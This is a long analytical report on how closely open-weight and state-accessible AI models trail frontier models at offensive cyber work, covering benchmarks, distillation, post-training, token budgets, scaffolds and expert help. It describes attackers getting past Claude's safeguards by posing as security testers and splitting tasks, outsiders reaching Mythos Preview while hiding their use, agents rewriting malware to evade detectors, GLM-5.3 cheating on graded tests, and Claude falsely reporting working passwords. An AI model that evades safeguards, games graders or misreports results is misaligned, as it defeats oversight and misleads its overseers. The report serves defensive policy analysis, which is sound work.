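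Z.ai published its own scores in the documentation for *GLM-5.3*. On CyberGym the model scored 84.5, just above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. The newest American models were well ahead on the harder tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 reached 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, which is only two months older, but Mythos 5 reached 78.0. On ExploitGym, a test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview had built 157 exploits. GLM-5.3 built 130 with six hours per flaw, and the two best models in Z.ai's comparison built 247 and 293.

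GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark but trails it on another. It scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, about three points below the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI got scores three points apart for the same model, GLM-5.2, so a gap of that size means little. On ExploitGym, with two hours per flaw, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits, two thirds as many as Mythos Preview.

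Outside testers broadly confirm the improvement. Japan's AI safety institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios (23 percent) at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model. On an Irregular benchmark of similar end-to-end tasks, Mythos Preview completed 29 percent of all its runs. GLM-5.3's figure is lower even though it needed only one success in several tries to complete a scenario, so if the two sets of tasks are comparable, it was still behind on long attacks. In separate evaluations, GLM-5.3 also broke instructions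 and cheated to get right answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), which is a reason to treat automatically graded scores with some care.

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had arrived. Abdullahi (2026) used a more cautious headline, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the point about safeguards hardly depends on the comparison, because anyone who downloads a model's weights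 can train away its refusals.

Barry's figure of six to seven months fits this less well. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, as is usual, the gap begins at the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. A model can nearly match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and still trail it on an index of fifteen tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has a better claim to have caught up. Moonshot announced it in late October and released the weights on November 4. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had first removed hacking material from the training data and practice environments, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the test measured the ability to write working exploits. Kimi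 K3 had scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in the government study, so Moonshot's test was probably ExploitBench or something very similar. If so, even the reduced score is far above Mythos Preview's 57 percent. The scores on Moonshot's test are the company's own figures, and Maier pointed out at the launch that nobody else could check them until the weights were out.

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. The 90.5 percent figure suggests that Moonshot had a stronger version in-house, and an export ban would not restrict domestic users. If Chinese developers keep limiting the hacking ability of the models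 they publish, open-weight models will become a worse guide to what a Chinese state attacker can use.

A downloadable model therefore came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits by the end of August, and another had probably passed it by early November. In April, the security expert Alex Stamos had forecast that open-weight models would catch up in about six months. He was about right whichever model one counts, since GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after the Mythos announcement and Kimi K3.1 Pro's a little under seven. In May, Anthropic's researchers had expected catching up to take another six to twelve months, but by Anthropic's own account it took about four at most.

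### From months to capability

A lag in months does not tell a defender how much less an attacker's model can do. Converting it requires the speed of progress. Researchers often measure this with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given reliability. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every D months, then a model that trails by L months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

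2^(L/D)

With L equal to D, the factor is exactly two. The difficulty is choosing D, because published doubling times measure different things.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study by Lyptus Research, looked at cyber tasks alone and measured task length by how long an expert takes. It found that the length of task models can complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. For the best models of early 2026, that length was a little over three hours. The study used seven existing collections of tasks and a new set of 291, with time estimates from ten offensive security professionals, *Import AI 452* reported. It also estimated that GLM-5, an open model Z.ai released in February 2026, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months, which matches the doubling time only by coincidence.

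AISI requires a higher success rate, 80 percent, and limits how much text a model may read and write per task. On its narrow tasks, it estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of their ability. METR reported the fastest of these estimates, 3.6 months at 50 percent success, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR's tasks are mostly software work and only partly related to hacking.

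| Doubling time | What it measures | Factor at a lag of 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months | Offensive security tasks, 50% success | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months | AISI's narrow cyber tasks, 80% success | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 3.6 months | Mostly software tasks, 50% success | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

If the best closed model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert eight hours, an attacker whose model is six months behind can expect the same success rate on tasks of roughly two and a half to four hours. The same lag produces a larger difference in ability when progress is faster, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference. For example, the best model can handle tasks a little over twice as long as the attacker's model can, whether the lag is six months and task length doubles every 5.7 months, or the lag is four months and task length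 doubles every 3.6 months.

The formula assumes smooth progress and treats all tasks of the same length as alike, and neither assumption suits exploits very well. A factor of two or three poorly describes the gap between zero successes and 20 out of 41. Time horizons also shift a good deal with how much computing a tester allows, so the attacker's disadvantage depends on resources as well as on the model.

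### A usable window, or a pointless restriction

AISI treats the lag as a short window for defenders to prepare. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren, by contrast, thinks open-weight models are advancing so quickly that restricting access to closed ones is moot.

They could agree on the number of months. The important factor is how many of those months each defender gets, which varied greatly in 2026.

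| Defender | First use of Mythos Preview | Weeks until GLM-5.3's weights (about August 28) | Weeks until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (November 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 24 | 26 | 36 |
| Launch partner with access from the announcement | April 7 | 20 | 30 |
| Organisation that joined in the expansion | June 2 | 12 | 22 |

Anthropic had at least half a year, enough to search its own code and install many fixes. A supplier that joined in June had perhaps twelve weeks before attackers could download a model of similar ability, and organisations outside the programme had no early access to Mythos Preview. Uren is largely right about that last group, except that they benefit when others fix the software they use. The case for restricting access is strongest for the lab and the few suppliers it depends on most.

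Cost is another reason not to rely on the window for long. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is much worse at the task, but once a good enough model can be downloaded, an attacker can afford to run it against a great many targets.

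## How state attackers get closer to frontier capability

The lag of four to seven months describes models that anyone can download. A state attacker may be closer to the frontier, because it can train a downloaded model further, use an American model under a false name, get a domestic model before its release, or steal from a lab. Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones, which helps explain why the lag for downloadable models isn't longer.

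### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or works through tasks, and a developer trains a "student" model on the results. The developer pays for a hard answer once and can then reuse it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice had spread from universities to industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors.

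In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The US agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

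Some details in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year.

China's foreign ministry responded the next day that the country's AI came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they had promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters.

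Observers disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubts that it is the main one. In his essay *GLM-5.3*, he argues that Z.ai can't copy practice environments, or the systems for running them at scale, from another model's answers. He gives more weight to release speed. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, during which Chinese developers keep improving their models. If Lambert is right, the American labs' unreleased models are further ahead than release dates suggest.

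If the agencies are right about Moonshot, distillation can work quickly. They wrote that the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, when the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total because of the June suspension. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, the data can only have influenced the last part of training.

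Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. It can't begin until the distiller can send the model questions, so a lab ordinarily keeps its whole private lead. If the agencies are right, the published Chinese models already benefit from distillation, so the measured lag of four to seven months includes its effect and would grow if distillation stopped.

Distillation may be hard to stop. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers move a model's reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Developers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described as harder to stop than direct collection. But in April,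 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Why Kimi K3 was weak at building exploits

A student model can learn only from the answers its teacher gives. Anthropic's safeguards block many requests for help with attacks, and Fable 5 passes risky ones to an older model, so someone distilling Fable 5 would collect few examples of its best exploit work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's results. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench, while the best American models did so on about half the tasks. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards for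 the test, so they measured skills that would have been hard to distill.

Kimi K3 might also have been weak at building exploits because Moonshot had given it too little practice. Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was far better at it. Maier infers that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot apparently needed only a few months to make up for whatever Kimi K3 had failed to learn from Claude.

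A distilled model can also do better than a likely teacher. For *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, the security firm dualuse tested Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ten scenarios built from flaws that its staff had found and never published. One of the flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better overall. Ten scenarios are too few to rank two models reliably, but GLM-5.1 can't have learned the solutions from published descriptions of the flaws.

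Distillation therefore probably gives Chinese developers general skill at coding and long tasks, and they add much of the exploit skill themselves. Blocking dangerous answers slows them less than it would if they relied on distillation alone.

### Training a published model further

Developers first train a base model on huge amounts of text, which is slow and expensive. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Writing exploits suits this method because a program can check whether an exploit worked.

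Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to the company's documentation for *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, and cyber skill grew faster than the company expected. Given six hours for each flaw on ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 could exploit 39, and GLM-5.3, released two months later, could exploit 130.

The American jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Z.ai was following, had also taken about two months. UK AISI had cautioned that the lag it measured couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Z.ai largely repeated it without training a new base model.

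A state could do the same with weights that are already public, which would let it skip the most expensive stage of training. It could also add its own practice tasks, since an intelligence service that has looked for flaws for years probably knows of some that nobody has published. It would have no reason to announce the result. The best model with public weights is therefore the minimum such a state can have, provided it has the computers to run it.

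It is uncertain how much further a hacking service could get. Z.ai's researchers have unusual experience, having worked on this line of models since 2021, and Lambert considers the company exceptionally good at post-training. A government agency starting from the same weights might need much longer, or it might ask a company like Z.ai to do the work.

Moonshot, by contrast, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. As post-training grew, the company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting flaws, and it traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It filtered out both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

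According to Maier, Moonshot itself built the test behind its scores of 90.5 percent without this filtering and 81 percent with it. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run any instructions the model chooses.

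ExploitBench uses flaws in a different program, part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored about the same on both tests, 33 and 32 percent, but that does not make them equivalent. K3.1 Pro's 81 percent on the other test therefore can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 57 percent on ExploitBench, and the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that K3.1 Pro has overtaken Mythos Preview. Moonshot itself says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that had been public for at least three months.

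Even without the attack material, K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's test. Most of the exploit skill seems to come from better general coding, so a developer can't remove it by filtering the data without accepting a model that is worse at coding. A state with the weights could try to restore the missing 9.5 points through further training, but it might not need to if Moonshot still has the unfiltered version and is willing to share it.

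### Using the labs' own public models

A state attacker can also open an account with an American developer, or get someone else to open one. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its Claude Code tool, which lets Claude write and run programs, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

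Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In a typical sequence, it spent one to four hours looking for a weakness and building an exploit, then a person took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. Claude also searched stolen data for valuable information. It sometimes reported having working passwords when it didn't, or presented public information as an important discovery, which slowed the attackers down because people had to check its results.

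Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually detected them by their volume of activity, investigated for ten days, and banned the group's accounts as it found them.

These attackers had no lag in the usual sense, because they used a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Once a model is on public sale, attackers who can get an account are held back by its safeguards, which include refusals, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring that leads to bans. The resellers that hide distillers from American companies could also hide hackers.

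When Fable 5's safeguards sent an attacker's risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, the attacker was a model generation behind. An attacker who could reliably get past the safeguards would have had the abilities of the restricted Mythos 5 from Fable 5's first day.

Anthropic's later record suggests that safeguards have mostly kept the attackers it catches on weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. One operation was an espionage campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Anthropic linked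 the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

This evidence is limited because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Martin also pointed out that the company gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

A lab's own model is poorly suited to attacking that lab, because every request runs on the lab's computers, where its staff can read the logs. A state that wanted Anthropic's weights would do better to use another company's model or one it can run on its own computers.

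### Unauthorised access and stolen weights

In April 2026, a small group of outsiders got access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to selected partners. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a Tom's Hardware article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how they did it. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used the access that came with the job. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. It knew the naming pattern from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had got into Mercor through a flaw in another supplier's open-source software.

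The group reportedly asked the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. A state attacker in the same position would have had one of the world's best hacking tools about six weeks after Anthropic's own staff, and more than four months before anyone could download a model nearly as good. Such access lasts only until somebody discovers it, and heavy use for hacking would stand out in the logs. But the group didn't need a powerful model to get in, and every company that receives early access adds employees and contractors through whom an attacker could do the same.

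Theft of the weights would end the lead at once, and the lab would have no logs of the attacker's use to read and no accounts to ban. If the theft happened during the lab's first weeks with a model, the attacker would have it before the lab's suppliers did. Once stripped of its safeguards, the stolen model could also be used as a teacher that answers any question about exploits. Labs keep copies without safeguards for research, and stealing one of those would save the attacker the work of removing them.

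### Models that outsiders cannot test

Chinese developers have private leads too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before it planned to publish the weights, and waited about as long with K3.1 Pro. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that selected security partners had GLM-5.3 during the two weeks before its weights came out. The actual leads are longer, because each company had its model for some time before the announcement. If Lambert is right that Z.ai needs only days to release a finished model, the full private lead may be a few weeks.

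It is not publicly known whether these companies give the Chinese government early access. US agencies believe Beijing probably knew about the distillation, but a government can know how a company trains its models without getting to use them. The government clearly regards hacking tools as sensitive. Its draft export rules cite the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). China could also set up an early-access arrangement like the voluntary American one without announcing it.

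If Chinese intelligence got each domestic model a month before its weights were released, its lag behind the frontier would be three to six months, modestly shorter than the general public's four to seven. A model that a state trained specifically for hacking and never meant to publish could shorten the lag much more, but there is no evidence from which to estimate how much.

Outside testers have trouble evaluating even announced models. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), UK AISI planned to run its usual comparison on Kimi K3 only once the weights were public. In the meantime, UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

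Real attacks may reveal little about a state's secret model. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers used Claude, which ran on servers Anthropic could monitor. When a state runs a model on its own machines, the victim sees only the break-in and may be unable to tell whether a person or a model found the flaw.

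## What skilled operators can do with a weaker model

A state attacker without access to the best model can still get more out of the one it has. It can let the model work longer or try more often, build better software around it, and have experienced hackers do the parts the model does badly. Any of these can offset some months of lag.

### Letting the model work longer

A model's token budget is the amount of text it may read and write on one task. A larger budget lets the model test more ideas and recover from more mistakes, and the attacker has to supply only money and computers. In Lyptus Research's study of cyber time horizons, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, this rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six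 months, safety researchers find*.

That is a 3.4-fold increase. The same study found that the time horizon of leading models doubles every 5.7 months, so an equal gain from newer models would take about ten months. On these numbers, an attacker whose model is six months behind could overtake a defender with the best model by using five times as many tokens, provided the defender kept to the smaller budget.

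Five times the tokens is probably worth less than ten months of model progress, though. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* appears to have rerun only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. UK AISI also found a smaller effect in its simulated attacks, where raising the budget tenfold, from 10 to 100 million tokens, improved results by up to 59 percent. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a factor of about 1.8 every six months, so six months of model progress improved results more than the tenfold increase in tokens did.

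UK AISI saw no sign that more tokens stop helping, and the operator needed no special skill to benefit from them. But each tenfold increase adds only about as much as the one before. If a model completes three more steps when its budget goes from 10 million to 100 million tokens, it needs about a billion to complete another three. The strongest models benefit too. When UK AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, these models solved so many of its narrow tasks that UK AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon for them.

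A state can afford many tokens. Heelan (2026) argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that governments should plan for a time when a state's hacking is limited more by how many tokens it can process than by how many hackers it employs. In Heelan's experiments, agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 built more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

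### Trying again and again

An attacker can also run a cheap model many times and hope that one run succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A full run on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If DeepSeek's model had a 5 percent chance of taking over the network in any one run, its chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs would be 1 − 0.95^71, or about 97 percent.

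The 5 percent is an assumption. DeepSeek V4 Pro gets stuck fairly early on this network, and if it lacks a skill that a later step requires, its chance is zero however often the attacker runs it. The large discount applies only to DeepSeek. GLM-5.2, an open model that did much better in the same tests, costs $46 per run, so $85 buys fewer than two attempts.

Attempts by the same model aren't independent either, because it tends to fail in the same way each time. If a model has a 50 percent chance per run of breaking into one network in ten and no chance against the other nine, its average success rate is again 5 percent per run. But 71 runs against a network chosen at random have about a 10 percent chance of getting in at least once, because repetition doesn't help against the nine networks the model can't break into.

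On a live network, unlike UK AISI's simulated one, failed attempts can alert the defenders. If the defenders had a 10 percent chance of noticing each failed run and shutting the attacker out, an attacker with a 5 percent chance of success per run would get in about 34 percent of the time, even with unlimited runs.

An attacker can avoid many of these alarms by practising on its own machines. It can install a copy of a browser, an operating system or a network device's software, let the model fail thousands of times, and use only the exploit that works. It can't do this with programs that a lab wrote for itself and never published, unless it steals them first. Repetition is therefore most useful against software that is also used outside the lab.

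### Better software around the model

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, divides up its work, checks the results and retries failed steps. It can greatly improve results without any change to the model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared versions of the same hacking agent on a practice exercise. One version added a layer that analysed the exercise as a game between attacker and defender and gave the model a summary of the best strategy. With this layer, the success rate rose from 13.3 to 42.9 percent, and the cost per success fell from $2.71 to $0.12. Four independent attempts with the plain version would have had about the same chance of succeeding at least once, but would not have lowered the cost per success.

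Two companies with early access to Mythos Preview have described how much their results depended on scaffolds. Cloudflare, whose network protects millions of websites, first ran an ordinary coding agent on its code. Its *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) estimates that one session on a 100,000-line program usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of it. The agent follows one idea at a time and then runs out of working memory.

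Cloudflare replaced this with a scaffold in which many agents do narrow jobs:

- One agent reads the whole program and maps which parts an outsider could reach.
- About fifty agents search at once, each for one type of flaw in one place.
- An agent with different instructions tries to disprove each finding.
- Further agents check whether an attacker could actually reach the flaw from outside, the step that Cloudflare considers most important.

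When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same scaffold, the models found a fair number of the same flaws. They typically described a flaw well and explained why it mattered, but stopped without finishing an attack. The scaffold brought them closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but did not give them its ability to combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credits its results to better models and better ways of using them. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers built a scaffold after Anthropic sent them a first batch of flaws in February. They started with Opus 4.6, which already found an impressive number of unknown flaws. Once the scaffold was in place, switching to Mythos Preview took almost no effort and improved every part of the process.

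Mozilla's breakdown of the security flaws it fixed in April gives a rough idea of how much the model contributed. Mythos Preview found about 300 of them, and other models using the same scaffold found fewer than 40. This was not a controlled comparison, since Mozilla did not say how long it ran each model, and the older ones had already found many of the easier flaws. Still, it would be hard to explain so wide a gap if the scaffold mattered much more than the model.

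A good scaffold also depends on knowing the target. Mozilla could reuse some of its software on other projects, but it had to adapt the whole process to Firefox's code, tools and habits, with constant feedback from the engineers who handled the flaws. An outsider could do much of this for an open-source browser, but would have neither the code for a lab's private systems nor feedback from its engineers.

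### Small models pointed at the right code

The startup AISLE has made the strongest case that the model matters less than the scaffold. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs its own system for finding and fixing flaws. But it also found all twelve flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption. It used a range of models, and Anthropic's were not consistently the best.

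In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the pieces of code that contained some of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system in a single answer and without tools. Finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw requires careful reasoning about how a computer handles very large numbers, and there the results varied widely, from a complete explanation of the flaw to a claim that the code was secure.

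*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objected that Fort had told the models where to look and given them hints about the kind of flaw. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on what these models could do alone, but argued that a good scaffold narrows the search for them.

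The models also reported flaws where there were none. When Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, 12 of the 18 answers still reported a flaw. Even at a much lower rate, false alarms could far outnumber real flaws in a large program. If 10 of its 10,000 functions have flaws and the model raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest, it produces about 500 false alarms and finds at most 10 of the flawed functions.

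AISLE then tried to answer the objection about the haystack in *System Over Model*. The company built a simple scaffold that scans an entire program without being told where to look. The scaffold repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, even with one of the smallest models from the first test, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Small models can therefore find at least some serious flaws without a person pointing to them. False alarms remain a problem, though probably a smaller one for attackers than for defenders. An attacker can discard any finding that does not quickly lead to a working exploit, while a defender who does that may leave a real flaw open.

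AISLE has much less evidence about exploits. Fort asked the models how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw, and most gave sensible plans. The full attack code was too long to send through the flaw at once. Mythos Preview had solved this by sending it in pieces, which none of the smaller models suggested. A few suggested plausible-looking shortcuts, but Fort did not test them, and the models had no tools to test them. As at Cloudflare, the weaker models fell short at turning flaws into a finished attack.

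### What experts add

An expert can do the steps that a weaker model usually fails. In a ten-step attack, for example, a model might complete nine of the steps 95 percent of the time each but the tenth only 5 percent of the time, so the whole attack would succeed in about 3 percent of attempts. If an expert did the tenth step reliably, this would rise to 63 percent. The expert's help would work even if the model could never do that step, in which case repeated attempts by the model alone would always fail.

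Models often fail in ways a person can correct. When the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on long simulated attacks, the model showed knowledge of the individual techniques, but Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that it had trouble ordering them and adapting them as the situation changed. An experienced operator who read its logs could have told it to go back three steps or drop an idea that wasn't working. Newer models are better at ordering and adapting techniques on their own, so the operator would have less to correct.

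Experts at an intelligence service also bring things that no amount of computing can replace:

- They know whom to attack. A supplier's forgotten server may be an easier way in than anything the lab runs.
- They may hold unpublished flaws and working exploits from years of earlier work.
- They can judge when an action would look suspicious and when to stop.

Skilled operators can also be patient. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that an attacker with a long time horizon can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. Patience makes a weaker model more useful, because a six-month lag matters little in an operation that lasts three years.

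AI agents already do some of this work. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes how the Russia-linked spies Anthropic caught using Claude had agents check whether security products recognised their malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Models are well suited to evading a known detector because they can check the result immediately, but guessing what would make a particular security team suspicious is harder to practise.

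There is little controlled evidence of how much a model helps an expert team, or how much an expert team improves a model's results. The closest study, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concerns beginners. Researchers gave hacking puzzles to novices and to technically trained people, a few of whom had some background in security. Participants had up to eight hours and could ask the best chatbots of August 2025 for help, but most failed to solve the harder puzzles. With the AI agents available in 2026, people without any security expertise can solve all of these puzzles.

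That study shows how far models now replace skill at the lower end. It cannot show what a state's best hackers add to a model that is already good, and its puzzles have no defenders who react. Stanford's *Calling for top cyber talent* sought top hackers for a study of hard-to-measure skills such as high-level planning, offering $2,000 for about ten hours' work. Until somebody publishes such results, estimates of what experts add rest on single cases and on arithmetic like the ten-step example above.

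One such case suggests that a good scaffold can replace some experience too. Otto reports that Anthropic found two Chinese undergraduates running Claude around the clock to search for flaws. A lead agent divided the work among other agents and kept notes from one session to the next. One project, on the software built into network devices, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Nobody has said how many were real, and the students were using one of the world's best models. But if two students could build such a system, a state hacking service can surely build one around a downloaded model.

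### Chinese groups using AI agents

By the summer of 2026, Chinese groups were trying to automate cyberattacks with AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described several cases on September 8. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) reports that one China-linked espionage group tried to use Google's Gemini to design a system that would examine a target network, reason about what it saw and carry out the next steps. Another was experimenting with a system to automate both the break-in and the work that follows it. It asked several models to write exploit scripts, draft deceptive emails and correct errors.

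A third group, which Google calls UNC6508, installed an open-weight model inside cloud accounts it had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this gave the group computing power at its victims' expense and let it avoid the monitoring of commercial AI services. UNC6508 has targeted medical, academic and military research in North America, as well as proprietary AI research, so a group like this might well take an interest in a frontier lab.

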